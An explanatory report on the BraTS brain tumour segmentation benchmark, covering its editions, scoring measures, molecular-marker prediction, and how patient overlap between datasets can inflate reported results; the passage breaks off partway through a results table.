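# The BraTS brain tumour dataset as a shared benchmark: how repeated use affects segmentation scores and molecular-prediction claims

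## What BraTS provides and what is built on it

The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) challenge is a yearly competition, run since 2012, for computer programs that outline brain tumours on MRI scans. The name also covers the datasets that the organisers release with each edition, which contain patients' scans and outlines that specialists drew or corrected. For most of its history BraTS dealt with glioma, a tumour that arises from the brain's supporting cells. Tang, Pitarch-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge*, put median survival for glioblastoma, the most aggressive common form in adults, at around 15 months even with surgery, radiotherapy and the drug temozolomide.

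Since 2023 BraTS has been a cluster of challenges that also covers tumours other than glioma. Its host workshop, BrainWorks (2026), lists 2026 segmentation challenges for metastases, children's tumours and generalisability, as well as one challenge on pathology and one on inpainting. Researchers still heavily use the glioma scans from earlier editions to train and compare segmentation programs. They also use data from the same patients for radiogenomics, the attempt to predict a tumour's molecular type from its scan.

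### Scans and tumour regions

BraTS has four MRI images of each patient's head, made with different scanner settings called sequences. Bonato, Nanni and Bertoldo (2025), in *Advancing Precision*, describe what each contributes. The plain T1 image shows anatomy. The contrast-enhanced T1 image, taken after an injection of gadolinium, is bright where the barrier between blood and brain has broken down, which marks active tumour. The T2 image highlights fluid and swelling. FLAIR is a T2 image that suppresses the signal from the fluid around the brain, so the edge of the swelling stands out. The organisers align all four images to a common template, resample them to one-cubic-millimetre voxels (3D pixels) and remove the skull.

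A segmentation mask labels every voxel as healthy tissue or as one of several parts of the tumour. BraTS combines these labels into three regions and scores each one. The enhancing tumour is the part that appears bright on contrast-enhanced T1. The tumour core adds the dead tissue in the middle and, in the older editions, solid tissue that does not enhance. A surgeon would typically remove this core. The whole tumour adds the surrounding zone that is bright on FLAIR, a mixture of swelling and invading tumour cells. Because the regions are nested, a voxel of enhancing tumour counts towards all three scores.

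In *Identifying the Best Machine Learning Algorithms for Brain Tumor Segmentation*, a summary of the first seven editions, Bakas, Reyes and colleagues (2018) caution that these regions are defined by image appearance and are not strict biological entities. A program that matches the reference mask perfectly has therefore reproduced what a neuroradiologist sees under an agreed protocol, without finding where the tumour cells end.

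### Training, validation and hidden test cases

The first organisers complained that nearly every group tested its method on a small private dataset, with its own choice of sequences, tumour parts and scores, so nobody could tell which methods were better. In *The Multimodal Brain Tumor Image Segmentation Benchmark (BRATS)*, Menze, Jakab and colleagues (2015) wanted to learn which strategies deserved further work, how well the best programs performed, and how they compared with human experts. They did not aim to study molecular prediction. They ran 20 algorithms on 65 real scans, each annotated by up to four raters, and on 65 simulated ones. No algorithm came top for all three tumour regions, and a vote among several good algorithms ranked above every individual algorithm.

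In a challenge like BraTS, every group tunes its own method on the same training data and then applies it to a common, independent test set. Menze and colleagues contrast this with the usual published comparison, where one group runs several methods and may know some of them better, or work harder on them, than others. According to the original announcement from MICCAI (2012), the medical imaging conference that hosted the event, teams would download the training data beforehand, see the test scans only on the day, and have twelve hours to return their outlines.

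Later editions split the data into three parts. Anyone who registers can download both scans and labels for the training cases. For the validation cases, participants receive only the scans, upload their predictions and get back a score, which is ranked on a leaderboard. Bakas and colleagues say this part was added in 2017 for fine-tuning algorithms. The organisers keep the test set hidden and use it for the final ranking. In 2021, participants did not see even the test scans. They submitted their program, packaged with everything it needed to run, and the organisers ran it, as Baid, Ghodasara and colleagues (2021) explain in *The RSNA-ASNR-MICCAI BraTS 2021 Benchmark on Brain Tumor Segmentation and Radiogenomic Classification*.

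The validation leaderboard allows multiple submissions, so a team can upload ten versions of its program and keep the one with the best score. The team has then used the validation cases to choose a version, even though the labels never left the server. A validation score is therefore weaker evidence than a score on the hidden test set, and a paper that reports "BraTS results" should state which of the two it means.

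Outside the competition, authors usually have labels only for the public training cases, so they commonly test their methods by cross-validation. With 1,000 patients, for example, an author might divide them into five groups of 200, train the program on four groups, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until each group has been the test group once. The average of the five results estimates how the method would do on new patients of the same kind. This estimate is fair if the author fixed the method beforehand. If the author cross-validates thirty variants and reports the best, the author has again used the same patients both to choose the variant and to evaluate it.

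### Measuring an outline

The main measure for a mask is the Dice score, which compares the predicted region P with the reference region R:

Dice = 2 × |P ∩ R| / (|P| + |R|)

The bars stand for the number of voxels, and P ∩ R is the overlap between the two regions. If a reference tumour has 1,000 voxels and a prediction has 800, of which 720 lie inside the reference, the prediction misses 280 tumour voxels and wrongly includes 80. Its Dice score is 2 × 720 / (800 + 1,000) = 0.80. Identical regions score 1 and regions with no overlap score 0. The formula does not count healthy voxels that both masks leave out. These voxels fill most of the head, so an empty mask would score highly on a measure that counted them.

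BraTS also reports the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point on one outline to the nearest point on the other. BraTS uses the 95th percentile of these distances instead of the maximum, so that a few stray voxels do not determine the result.

### The molecular markers

Pathologists used to classify gliomas by how they looked under the microscope. The current World Health Organization scheme also relies on genes, and *The Price of Precision* (Guarnaccia and Cavallaro, 2026) describes its three main types of adult diffuse glioma. Astrocytoma and oligodendroglioma have an IDH mutation, a change in the gene IDH1 or IDH2, while glioblastoma does not. Oligodendroglioma also has the 1p/19q codeletion, the loss of one arm of chromosome 1 and one arm of chromosome 19, which distinguishes it from astrocytoma. Treatment depends on the type. Patients with oligodendroglioma live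 longer with radiation plus a particular three-drug chemotherapy than with radiation alone, and an IDH mutation can make a patient eligible for drugs that inhibit the mutant enzyme.

MGMT promoter methylation affects how tumours respond to temozolomide, a drug that kills tumour cells by damaging their DNA. The MGMT gene codes for an enzyme that repairs this damage. In some tumours, chemical tags (methyl groups) on the gene's control region, the promoter, silence the gene, so the damage remains. Skarin, Hallbeck and colleagues (2026), in *MGMT promoter methylation status for glioblastoma*, followed 451 Swedish patients who received radiotherapy with temozolomide. Median survival was 26.6 months with methylation and 12.9 months without. Doctors use methylation status to guide treatment, especially when the drug's side effects are a serious concern. *Variant allelic frequencies of driver mutations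 can identify gliomas* reports that elderly patients may still receive temozolomide if their tumour is methylated, and that many trials admit patients by MGMT status.

Laboratories measure all three markers in surgically removed tissue by staining it with antibodies, attaching fluorescent probes to its chromosomes, or sequencing its DNA. Guarnaccia and Cavallaro give average costs of about €290 for antibody staining, €795 for fluorescent probes and €1,538 for a targeted sequencing panel. A common method for MGMT is pyrosequencing, which measures the percentage of methylation at a few sites in the promoter. There is no consensus on what percentage counts as methylated. Skarin and colleagues propose 8% or less for unmethylated and 11% or more for methylated, with a grey zone between. The hospitals behind BraTS 2021 did not all use the same assay or threshold, so Baid and colleagues could release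 only a yes-or-no label, which is an imperfect reference for training a classifier.

Patients already have an MRI before surgery, so a reliable prediction from the scan would be available before the operation, would cover tumours that are hard to reach, and might help hospitals without a molecular laboratory. In a survey that Guarnaccia and Cavallaro cite, fewer than 15% of centres in low- and middle-income countries had access to modern sequencing. But the prediction would have to be accurate, because if a program wrongly labels a patient unmethylated, that patient could miss out on the one drug likely to help.

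### Measuring a classifier

Accuracy is the share of patients whom a classifier labels correctly, and it means little unless the reader knows how common each class is. In the Swedish cohort, 248 of the 451 tumours were unmethylated, so a program that labelled every tumour unmethylated, without using the scans, would be right for 55% of patients. An accuracy of 60% would be only five percentage points better. The baseline is higher for a rarer marker. If 90 in 100 patients lack a mutation, a program that labels it absent in every patient is 90% accurate.

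Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of correct answers in each class. The program that always predicts "absent" gets 100% of one class right and 0% of the other, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin would average.

Most classifiers give each patient a number instead of a yes or no. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher number than a random negative one. Suppose two methylated tumours receive 0.9 and 0.4, and three unmethylated ones receive 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The methylated tumour has the higher number in five of the six possible pairs of one methylated and one unmethylated tumour, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. The AUC does not depend on how common the classes are, but Baid and colleagues, who chose it to rank the 2021 competition on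 MGMT, note that it has "no straightforward clinical meaning". A classifier with a high AUC can still give inaccurate probabilities.

### One set of patients, many uses

The three societies behind the 2021 edition, RSNA-ASNR-MICCAI (2021), allow use of the data "for all purposes" with proper citation. They also supply a key that links BraTS patients to The Cancer Imaging Archive (TCIA), a public store of scans. Many of those patients are also in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), where researchers can look up their molecular data. Many groups have used BraTS. The summary by Bakas and colleagues alone lists 170 affiliations, and *Towards fully automated deep-learning-based brain tumor segmentation* (2022) calls BraTS the main reference for performance in the field. *Brain Tumor Segmentation with Special Emphasis on the Non-Enhancing Brain Tumor Compartment* (2026) reports that the 2022 training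 and validation cases were the same as those of 2021, so new editions do not always bring new public patients.

Hundreds of groups develop, select and test their programs on largely the same patients, some of them for tasks that BraTS was not designed around. A neuroradiologist can check a tumour outline against the scan it was drawn from, but a molecular label comes from a laboratory, and its frequency may differ between hospitals for reasons unrelated to how tumours look.

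Tang and colleagues have planned a task for 2027 that asks programs to tell glioma from meningioma, a tumour of the brain's lining, on BraTS scans from 26 institutions. Sixteen of these supplied only gliomas and two only meningiomas. The organisers acknowledge that tumour type and hospital almost coincide. A program could therefore do well by recognising the hospital from how its images look, without having learned anything about tumours, and balanced accuracy would not reveal this.

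### Four reasons why a result may not hold

Data leakage means that information about the test cases reaches the model or its developer before the test. Benchmark overfitting occurs when repeated selection on a fixed set of cases improves results on those cases, but the improvement does not carry over to new ones. External validation means testing a model on patients from institutions that contributed nothing to its development.

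The simplest reason for a result to fail is an error in the code or in the split between training and test data. For example, two scans of one patient may fall on opposite sides of the split, so the program is tested on a tumour it was trained on. Researchers can correct the error and rerun the same experiment on the same patients, and if the score drops, the error had inflated it.

Choosing the best of many attempts can inflate a score even if no single run contains a mistake. If twenty programs guess at random on 100 patients, half of them methylated, each will get about 50 right, but the best of the twenty will get about 59 on average. A paper that describes only that program will seem to report a modest discovery. Menze and colleagues mentioned early on that new data could address the risk of "over-fitting this one particular dataset". Researchers can detect the inflation by running the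 chosen program, unchanged, on new patients from the same hospitals.

A program that works well where it was developed can fail on a different patient population. Differences in scanners, proportions of tumour types or laboratory thresholds may change the result. In this case, the score holds up on new patients from the original hospitals but falls on patients from elsewhere.

The last possibility is that the marker leaves no trace on these four sequences. A properly measured AUC will then be near 0.5 everywhere, including at the original hospitals, and any clearly higher figure must come at least partly from leakage, selection, luck or a link between marker and hospital. This is also the hardest of the four possibilities to establish, because a study may fail to find a signal only because it has too few patients or a poor method.

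A failed external validation alone is consistent with all four explanations. To distinguish between them, researchers also need the corrected split and data from new patients at the original hospitals, and few groups have both.

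## Tracing which patients a BraTS study used

A program "trained on BraTS" may have learned from 35 cases or from 1,251, depending on the edition. The yearly editions share many patients with each other and with the public collections that researchers often use for external testing. To tell whether a program was tested on new patients, a reader has to know which edition the study used, which part of it, and where those cases came from.

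### Glioma editions from 2012 to 2026

The case counts up to 2021 in the table below come from Baid and colleagues. Bonato and colleagues trace what the organisers kept and replaced in each edition. The 2024 figure is the number of scans that Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) obtained when they pooled ten brain tumour datasets for *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MR imaging with artificial intelligence*. The 2025 figures cover only labelled cases and come from *A Simple yet Effective Framework for Pre-treatment and Post-treatment Glioma Segmentation* (2026).

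| Edition | Training / validation / test cases | Added or changed | Carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 35 / none / 15 | First real scans, from four institutions | – |
| 2013 | 35 / none / 25 | Ten test cases | All real cases from 2012 |
| 2014–2016 | 200 / none / 38, then 53, then 191 | Archive scans, some from after surgery | The 2013 data |
| 2017 | 285 / 46 / 146 | Newly outlined TCGA scans from before surgery | Cases from 2012–2013 |
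| 2018 | 285 / 66 / 191 | Different validation and test sets | The 2017 training set |
| 2019 | 335 / 125 / 166 | More training and validation cases | Earlier training cases |
| 2020 | 369 / 125 / 166 | More training cases | Nearly all labelled 2019 cases |
| 2021 | 1,251 / 219 / 570 | More public and private collections, MGMT labels | TCGA and other earlier cases |
| 2022 | 1,251 / 219 / 815 | 150 African and 95 children's test cases | All 2021 cases |
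| 2023 | 1,251 / 219 / enlarged | More test cases | 2021 training and validation cases |
| 2024 | 1,538 scans | Scans from after treatment, a label for the surgical cavity | No pre-treatment scans |
| 2025 | 1,251 pre-treatment and 1,621 post-treatment | Both kinds of scan in one task | A pre-treatment set as large as the 2021 training set |
| 2026 | – | No separate adult glioma task in the BrainWorks programme | – |

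Sources disagree slightly about the early years. Bonato and colleagues, for example, count 30 real training cases in 2012 instead of 35.

Results from 2014 to 2016 need more care than the table suggests, because the organisers made most of the reference masks for those years by merging the outputs of the best algorithms from 2012 and 2013. Experienced raters then inspected the merged masks. The organisers dropped these data in 2017. Neuroradiologists reviewed the 262 patients in TCGA's glioblastoma collection (TCGA-GBM) and the 199 in its lower-grade glioma collection (TCGA-LGG), found 135 and 108 preoperative scans respectively, and outlined the tumours again. Scores on BraTS 2015 and BraTS 2017 may therefore include some of the same patients but rely on different reference masks.

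The 2023 glioma task reused the 2021 training and validation cases. Bonato and colleagues describe these cases as identical in both years, with 1,470 patients in all, and report that the organisers enlarged only the test set. The organisers did, however, change the mask label for enhancing tumour from 4 to 3. Two other 2023 tasks, one on synthesising a missing MRI sequence and one on augmenting training data, also used the 2021 cases. More recently, *GLI-AL* added labels for normal anatomy and for a second kind of brain lesion to the 1,251 training cases of 2023. Anyone who trained a program on BraTS 2021 and tested it on GLI-AL would therefore be testing it on its training patients.

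The 2024 edition instead used scans of patients who had already had treatment. These scans can contain a cavity where the surgeon removed tumour, so a score from 2024 measures a different task. For 2025 the organisers put both kinds of scan into one competition. Astaraki, in *Update Regarding the BraTS-GLI Evaluation Procedure*, told participants that they could tell the two apart by filename and apply a separate model to each, but that the evaluation would cover all cases together.

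Thirty-four patients appear in both the pre-treatment and post-treatment parts of the 2025 data. *A Simple yet Effective Framework for Pre-treatment and Post-treatment Glioma Segmentation* kept all scans of each of these patients on the same side of its split. It also counts 1,133 patients among the 1,251 pre-treatment cases. If these are the 2021 training cases, as the matching total indicates, 118 of them are additional scans of patients already in the set. Splitting them at random by case can therefore cause leakage, yet many papers use "case" and "patient" as synonyms for these data.

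### What the 2021 edition contains

The 2021 edition matters most because its public cases remained in use for years and it introduced the MGMT labels. Its organisers combined several TCIA collections with scans that hospitals contributed directly, and 1,251 of the 2,040 cases have public labels.

The set for molecular work is much smaller. Baid and colleagues list known MGMT status as an inclusion criterion, but Chen, Wang and Yang (2025), in *mpMRI‐based MGMT methylation status prediction for glioblastoma through off‐the‐shelf deep features*, found public MGMT labels for only 585 of the 1,251 training cases. "Trained on BraTS 2021" can therefore mean 585 or 1,251 cases, and a paper should state which.

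The Cancer Imaging Archive lists the public collections that went into each part of the 2021 data. The next table adds each collection's size to those lists and, where published, the number of its patients in BraTS. Most of the sizes come from Calabrese, Villanueva-Meyer and colleagues (2021), *The University of California San Francisco Preoperative Diffuse Glioma MRI (UCSF-PDGM) Dataset*. The sizes of the two large university collections come from *Federated radiomics analysis of preoperative MRI across institutions* and RSNA's *UCSF Preoperative Diffuse Glioma MRI Dataset*.

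| Collection | Patients | Known overlap with BraTS | In the archive's list for MGMT training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCGA-GBM | 262 | 135 pre-operative scans, from 2017 on | Yes |
| TCGA-LGG | 199 | 108 pre-operative scans, from 2017 on | No |
| UPenn-GBM (University of Pennsylvania) | 671 | 403 in the 2021 training set | Yes |
| UCSF-PDGM (University of California San Francisco) | 501 | 299 in the 2021 data | Not divided by task |
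| CPTAC-GBM (a protein study of glioblastoma) | 66 | Some | Yes |
| IvyGAP (a glioblastoma atlas) | 39 | Some | Yes |
| ACRIN-FMISO-Brain (a trial of oxygen imaging) | 45 | Some | No |

*A single model for glioblastoma segmentation with and without T2-FLAIR* removed the UPenn-GBM collection from the 1,251 training cases and had 848 left. The 403 removed cases, almost a third of the public training set, therefore come from one university. The true overlap may be larger, since the archive also lists UPenn-GBM as a source of validation cases.

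### When an outside collection is not outside

Suppose a team trains a segmentation program on all 1,251 cases and then tests it on UPenn-GBM. The training data already included about 60% of the UPenn-GBM patients, along with their reference masks. The test still looks external because the collection has its own name, download page and publication. The overlap is about the same for UCSF-PDGM, and a little over half for each of the two TCGA collections.

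A high score would then partly reflect what the program remembers about particular tumours, which makes this an error in the split.

The overlap also depends on the task. The archive's list for MGMT training does not include TCGA-LGG, so a classifier trained only on the MGMT cases could be tested on TCGA-LGG without reusing patients. But many molecular classifiers first need a mask to find the tumour. If the model that draws the mask was trained on all 1,251 cases, its training data probably included some of the TCGA-LGG patients, even though the classifier's did not.

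Using two editions of BraTS raises the same problem. *Brain tumor segmentation using deep learning* describes training on 285 cases from BraTS 2018 and testing on 358 cases, of which 292 came from BraTS 2021. Since the 2021 edition absorbed earlier cases, a reader needs to know whether any of those 292 were also among the 285. *MTF-Net* uses BraTS 2019, with 335 labelled cases, and BraTS 2021, with 1,251. Even if researchers train and test separately within each edition, so that nothing leaks, good scores on both are not independent successes, because the editions share many tumours.

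Authors can avoid the problem by removing a whole collection from the training data. *A single model for glioblastoma segmentation with and without T2-FLAIR* kept the 403 cases from UPenn-GBM for the final test and trained on the remaining 848. *Federated radiomics analysis of preoperative MRI across institutions* used BraTS 2021 alongside UPenn-GBM and both TCGA collections, and removed the patients in those three collections from its BraTS data.

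### Checking for shared patients

To check which patients a study used, its author first lists the edition, part (training, validation or test) and version of every dataset, including any used to train an earlier component. The version matters because collections change slightly after release. For instance, published patient totals for UCSF-PDGM include 495, 500 and 501.

The author next matches identifiers. BraTS renames its cases, so a patient's name there differs from the one in the original collection. The Cancer Imaging Archive provides a spreadsheet, the crosswalk, that links each 2021 BraTS name to an archive name where one exists. The author looks up every BraTS training case in it, notes the collection and patient number, and searches for that number in the proposed test set. For the 2017 to 2020 editions, the organisers supplied a separate key to the names in the TCGA collections.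 The author should remove every scan of a matching patient from the test set, even if only one of those scans is in BraTS.

The crosswalk has gaps. Hospitals contributed some cases that have no counterpart in The Cancer Imaging Archive, which lists them separately. The archive also warns that the record of which original image became which BraTS volume has been "lost to time", so its lists are a best effort at reconstruction. In most cases it could identify the collection, the patient and the scan date, which is enough to find a shared patient but not always the precise image. The archive's total of 1,480 patients is also ten more than the 1,470 public training and validation cases.

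Comparing the images themselves can find pairs that the names miss. The author aligns both scans to the same template and computes the correlation between their voxels:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the brightness of voxel i in the two scans, and ā and b̄ are the average brightness of each scan. Two copies of one image have r = 1, even if one copy is uniformly brighter or has higher contrast. Comparing all 1,251 training cases with the 501 patients in UCSF-PDGM gives about 627,000 pairs, which a computer can handle. The pairs with the highest r are then checked by eye.

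Correlation will miss a patient whose two scans come from different dates, since the tumour may have grown and the head will lie differently in the scanner. It can also miss a copied scan if the two datasets were preprocessed differently, for example in how the skull was removed from the images. Searching for copied images is therefore different from searching for shared patients, a distinction that *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) also makes for another public collection of tumour images.

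The last step is to ask the people who hold the original records, because only they can connect two pseudonyms to one person. Sometimes this is the only way to find out whether two datasets share patients, because the published descriptions don't explain it. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* tested a program trained on BraTS 2020 on 39 patients from Río Hortega University Hospital and 95 glioma patients from BraTS-Africa, neither of which overlaps with BraTS 2020. The archive's release of BraTS-Africa and the public challenge set each have 95 glioma cases, but the papers describing them do not explain how the two relate. The study therefore used only the archive's release. Anyone who combined the two without asking might count the same patients twice.

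### Two published audits

Ruffle and colleagues wanted to predict whether a tumour would take up contrast agent from scans made without it. Their final dataset had 11,089 scans, including BraTS 2021, UPenn-GBM and UCSF-PDGM. Knowing that these three overlapped, they contacted the principal investigators to identify the shared cases. As a second check, they flagged any lesions whose voxel-wise correlation exceeded 0.95, and they report removing the flagged duplicates.

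The procedure is a good model, but the published numbers do not show that it removed any patients. The appendix lists 3,905 scans from the authors' own hospital and 7,184 from nine public datasets, which add up to exactly 11,089. These include all 1,470 public BraTS cases and all 501 UCSF-PDGM patients. If the authors had removed the 299 patients these two sets share, at least one of these counts should be smaller.

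Their total of 8,548 patients may also be too high. It equals the 1,364 patients from their own hospital plus one patient for every external scan. But the external data include 1,538 post-treatment BraTS scans, and patients in the 2025 release of such scans have more than two each on average.

Ruffle and colleagues randomly assigned 90% of patients to training and 10% to testing. If the 403 UPenn and 299 UCSF patients remained in the data twice, and the split treated each copy as a separate person, the chance of a patient's two copies being separated would be 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. About 126 of the 702 patients would then have one copy in training and the other in the test set of 1,109 scans. The effect on the results might still be small, but readers could rule it out only if Ruffle and colleagues published the number of duplicates they found in each pair of datasets.

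Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *FSS-UBrain*, developed a program that outlines a tumour after receiving one labelled example slice. They trained it on BraTS 2020 and looked for other editions to test it on. They compared each candidate case with all 369 labelled BraTS 2020 cases, both by name, after converting names to a standard form, and by a fingerprint computed from the four images and the mask. They excluded any case that matched on either. This left no cases from BraTS 2017 or 2018 and only one from BraTS 2019, so they did not count these editions as independent.

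In the same audit, Truong and colleagues excluded none of the 1,251 BraTS 2023 training cases. They used ten as labelled examples and tested on the other 1,241. The lack of exclusions is hard to reconcile with the history of the data, because the 2023 training cases are the same as those of 2021, and both the 2020 and 2021 editions drew on the TCGA collections.

The most likely explanation is that the audit missed the shared patients. Fingerprints normally match only if two files have the same contents, so the switch from 4 to 3 in the masks would change any fingerprint that includes the mask. The organisers also used a newer skull-removal method in 2021, which could alter the images. The names had changed too, and only the organisers' key can link the old names to the new ones.

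The program's average Dice score was 0.831 on the BraTS 2020 test cases, 0.834 on BraTS 2023 and 0.780 on BraTS-Africa. Shared patients could explain why the score did not drop on BraTS 2023, but so could similar hospitals and scanners. Until someone reruns the test with the crosswalk, BraTS-Africa is the better evidence of how the program performs elsewhere.

### A claimed external cohort before and after cleaning

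Chen and colleagues reported how many patients BraTS shared with the dataset they chose for external validation. They trained an MGMT classifier on the 585 labelled BraTS cases and planned to test it on UCSF-PDGM. The version they used had 495 patients, 328 of them with known MGMT status. They found that 247 of those 328, about three quarters, were already in BraTS, so they removed them and tested on the remaining 81.

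On the 81 patients, the classifier's average AUC was 0.624, compared with 0.666 in cross-validation on BraTS. The paper gives no AUC for all 328 patients, so it is unclear how much including the 247 familiar ones would have inflated the score. As a hypothetical example, suppose a classifier labels 222 of the 247 familiar patients correctly (90%) but only 49 of the 81 new ones (60%). Its accuracy on the full cohort would be 83% (271 of 328), which would hide how much worse it does on patients it has not seen.

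Cleaning the data makes the AUC estimate less precise. If about 50 of the 81 patients had methylated tumours, as the proportion in the whole collection suggests, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.75. The result is therefore compatible with anything from almost no signal to a useful one.

The 81 patients are not in BraTS, but they come from the same hospital as the 247 who are. Calabrese and colleagues report that the hospital scanned everyone in the collection on one model of scanner and used one type of laboratory test for MGMT. Testing on the 81 can show whether a result depended on memorised patients or a lucky selection, but it is not an external validation.

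External validation with the same data would require removing the UCSF patients from the training set instead. That would leave at least 338 labelled cases for training and all 328 UCSF patients for testing. For the same AUC, the confidence interval would shrink to about 0.56 to 0.69, but the classifier would be trained on as few as 58% of the original cases.

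## Reading a BraTS segmentation score

A Dice score of 0.90 "on BraTS" can come from cross-validation on the public training cases, from the validation leaderboard or from the hidden test set. The score also depends on how the author calculated Dice, because the organisers introduced a stricter version in 2023. Papers often compare scores across these settings, which can make a program look better or worse than it is.

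### One program, four scores

Ferreira, Solak and colleagues (2024), in *How we won BraTS 2023 Adult Glioma challenge?*, combined nine models that they had trained on real scans and on scans with artificial tumours. Their paper gives four scores for how well this combination outlined the whole tumour:

| Cases | Original Dice | Lesion-wise Dice |
|---|---|---|
| 1,251 training cases | 0.943 | 0.866 |
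| 219 validation cases | 0.929 | 0.901 |

The lesion-wise score is the stricter one. It is higher on the validation cases partly because the team deleted small predicted regions there.

Faanes, Bouget and colleagues (2025), in *A unified FLAIR hyperintensity segmentation model for various CNS tumor types*, introduce the 2023 winner with a whole-tumour score of 86.63%, which matches the lesion-wise figure for the training cases. But they compare their own program, which scored 0.909 in cross-validation on 1,291 cases, with the best leaderboard score, 0.91 on 219 cases. A reader who compared 0.909 with 86.63% would think the new program had beaten the winner by about four percentage points.

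Faanes and colleagues also average Dice only over tumours that their program found. This barely affects the glioma score, because the program found 99.85% of those tumours. For metastases, it found 92.4% and scored 0.80, compared with 0.60 for the best BraTS entry. Counting each missed case as zero would lower its score to 0.74. They acknowledge that the results are not directly comparable and that the leaderboard scores may be too high.

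### How lesion-wise scoring works

The original Dice score treats all tumour tissue in a scan as one object. If a patient has one large tumour and one small one, a program can miss the small one and still score almost as high. When the BraTS organisers introduced the lesion-wise score, they argued that finding small, separate lesions is just as important in the clinic.

The calculation starts with one tumour region, such as the enhancing tumour. The evaluation software slightly expands the reference mask, so that fragments close to a lesion count as part of it, and then identifies each connected piece as a lesion. Since 2024, the BraTS software has expanded the predicted mask too. It calculates a Dice score for every lesion that the program found and gives zero for every lesion that it missed or invented:

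Lesion-wise Dice = (sum of Dice scores of found lesions) / (found + missed + invented lesions)

Suppose a program outlines a tumour of 50,000 voxels with a Dice score of 0.92 but also marks a separate cluster of 60 healthy voxels as tumour. The original score stays at about 0.92. The lesion-wise score is (0.92 + 0) / 2 = 0.46, because the false cluster counts as a second lesion with a score of 0.

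Ferreira and colleagues scored the same masks both ways, so any difference between the scores comes from the measure. On the training cases, the score of a standard nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation program that configures itself automatically for each dataset, fell from 0.939 to 0.833 for the whole tumour, from 0.920 to 0.869 for the tumour core and from 0.883 to 0.817 for the enhancing tumour. Its average score fell by 0.075. Across all nine models, the fall ranged from 0.068 to 0.104.

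Teams responded by deleting small predicted regions, which can raise their scores even though the measure was meant to reward detecting small lesions. Jain, Willems and colleagues (2025), who won the 2025 adult glioma task, report in *On-the-Fly Data Augmentation for Brain Tumor Segmentation* that this raised their enhancing-tumour score from 0.792 to 0.816 on 430 held-out cases. They advise against doing it in the clinic, where it could hide small lesions.

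The 2025 task also used normalised surface Dice (NSD), the share of the two outlines' surfaces that lie within a set distance, or tolerance, of each other. The score depends heavily on the tolerance. *Training Beyond Convergence* (2026) reports that an nnU-Net's whole-tumour NSD was 0.552 at 0.5 mm and 0.836 at 1 mm on the same masks.

### Why Auto3DSeg scored lower on the hidden test

Auto3DSeg is a toolkit that analyses a dataset and trains a segmentation program with little user input. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) used it to come second in adult glioma, as described in *Auto3DSeg for Brain Tumor Segmentation from 3D MRI in BraTS 2023 Challenge*. They report an average Dice of 0.920 in cross-validation and 0.824 on the hidden test, where the whole tumour scored 0.836 and the tumour core and enhancing tumour averaged 0.818.

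Myronenko and colleagues conclude that the hidden cases differ substantially from the training cases. They add that one of their five cross-validation groups, which scored 0.808, did match the hidden test. But the five group scores average 0.899, not the reported 0.920. If 0.920 is correct, the low group must have scored about 0.913, and no group resembled the hidden test. The drop from the cross-validation average to the hidden-test score is therefore either 0.075, using 0.899, or 0.096, using 0.920.

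The change of measure could explain either possible drop, since both fall within the range that Ferreira and colleagues found when they changed only the measure. The organisers used lesion-wise scoring in 2023, whereas the cross-validation scores are almost certainly original Dice. The paper does not discuss this difference.

Auto3DSeg's other results also suggest that it outlined most hidden tumours well. On average, it correctly marked 93.6% of whole-tumour voxels and wrongly marked 0.05% of the rest, or about 4,400 of the roughly 8.9 million voxels in a BraTS scan. Faanes and colleagues report that BraTS gliomas average 98,000 voxels before surgery. For a tumour of that size, these rates give an original Dice of about 0.94. For a tumour half that size, they give about 0.92. These estimates are rough because they combine averages over many patients.

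Differences between the training and test cases may still have contributed to the drop. Ferreira and colleagues report that the 2023 test set had many more routine clinical scans. Their standard nnU-Net had a lesion-wise average of 0.843 for the two smaller regions on the training cases, 0.025 higher than Auto3DSeg's on the hidden test set. The two models' whole-tumour scores were nearly equal. Scoring Auto3DSeg's cross-validation masks lesion by lesion would show how much of the drop remains. Until that is done, the drop is weak evidence of a population difference and even weaker evidence of benchmark overfitting.

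### How BraTS ranks programs

For every patient, tumour region and measure, the organisers rank all programs from best to worst. They then average each program's ranks, and the program with the lowest average rank wins. The program with the highest average score therefore does not always win.

Suppose program A scores 0.90, 0.90 and 0.20 on three patients, and program B scores 0.89, 0.89 and 0.80. B has the higher mean, 0.86 against 0.67. But A ranks first on two of the three patients, so it wins on average rank, 1.33 against 1.67, even though it failed badly on the third.

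In *Pre- and Post-Treatment Glioma Segmentation with the Medical Imaging Segmentation Toolkit*, Celaya, Netherton and colleagues (2025) tested a clean-up step for their toolkit, MIST, that relabelled small patches of predicted enhancing tumour as surrounding abnormal tissue, among other changes. The average Dice rose from 0.805 to 0.823 for enhancing tumour and from 0.820 to 0.835 for the core. Yet this version had the worst average rank of the four they compared, because it greatly improved a few bad cases but slightly harmed a larger number. They entered the version without any clean-up and tied for third place in 2025. A hospital most worried about rare, serious failures might have preferred the version with relabelling.

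Ranks are also uncertain, because a different set of patients could produce a different order. According to *The 2024 Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge* (2024), the organisers assess this uncertainty with a permutation analysis. Such an analysis generally swaps two teams' results on a random selection of patients, recalculates the gap between the teams and repeats this many times. If these swaps often produce a gap as large as the real one, the data do not establish which team is better.

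### Whether the 2025 gaps exceed chance

The 2025 adult glioma test had about 800 cases from before and after treatment. Jain and colleagues won with three nnU-Nets, two of them trained with artificial tumours. *A Simple yet Effective Framework for Pre-treatment and Post-treatment Glioma Segmentation* describes the runner-up, RC-aware nnU-Net, which used one model per scan. The next table shows the results for the surgical cavity, where the runner-up had its largest lead over the programs below it.

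| Rank | Program | Lesion-wise Dice, mean ± SD | NSD at 1 mm, mean ± SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three-model nnU-Net | 0.889 ± 0.253 | 0.890 ± 0.247 |
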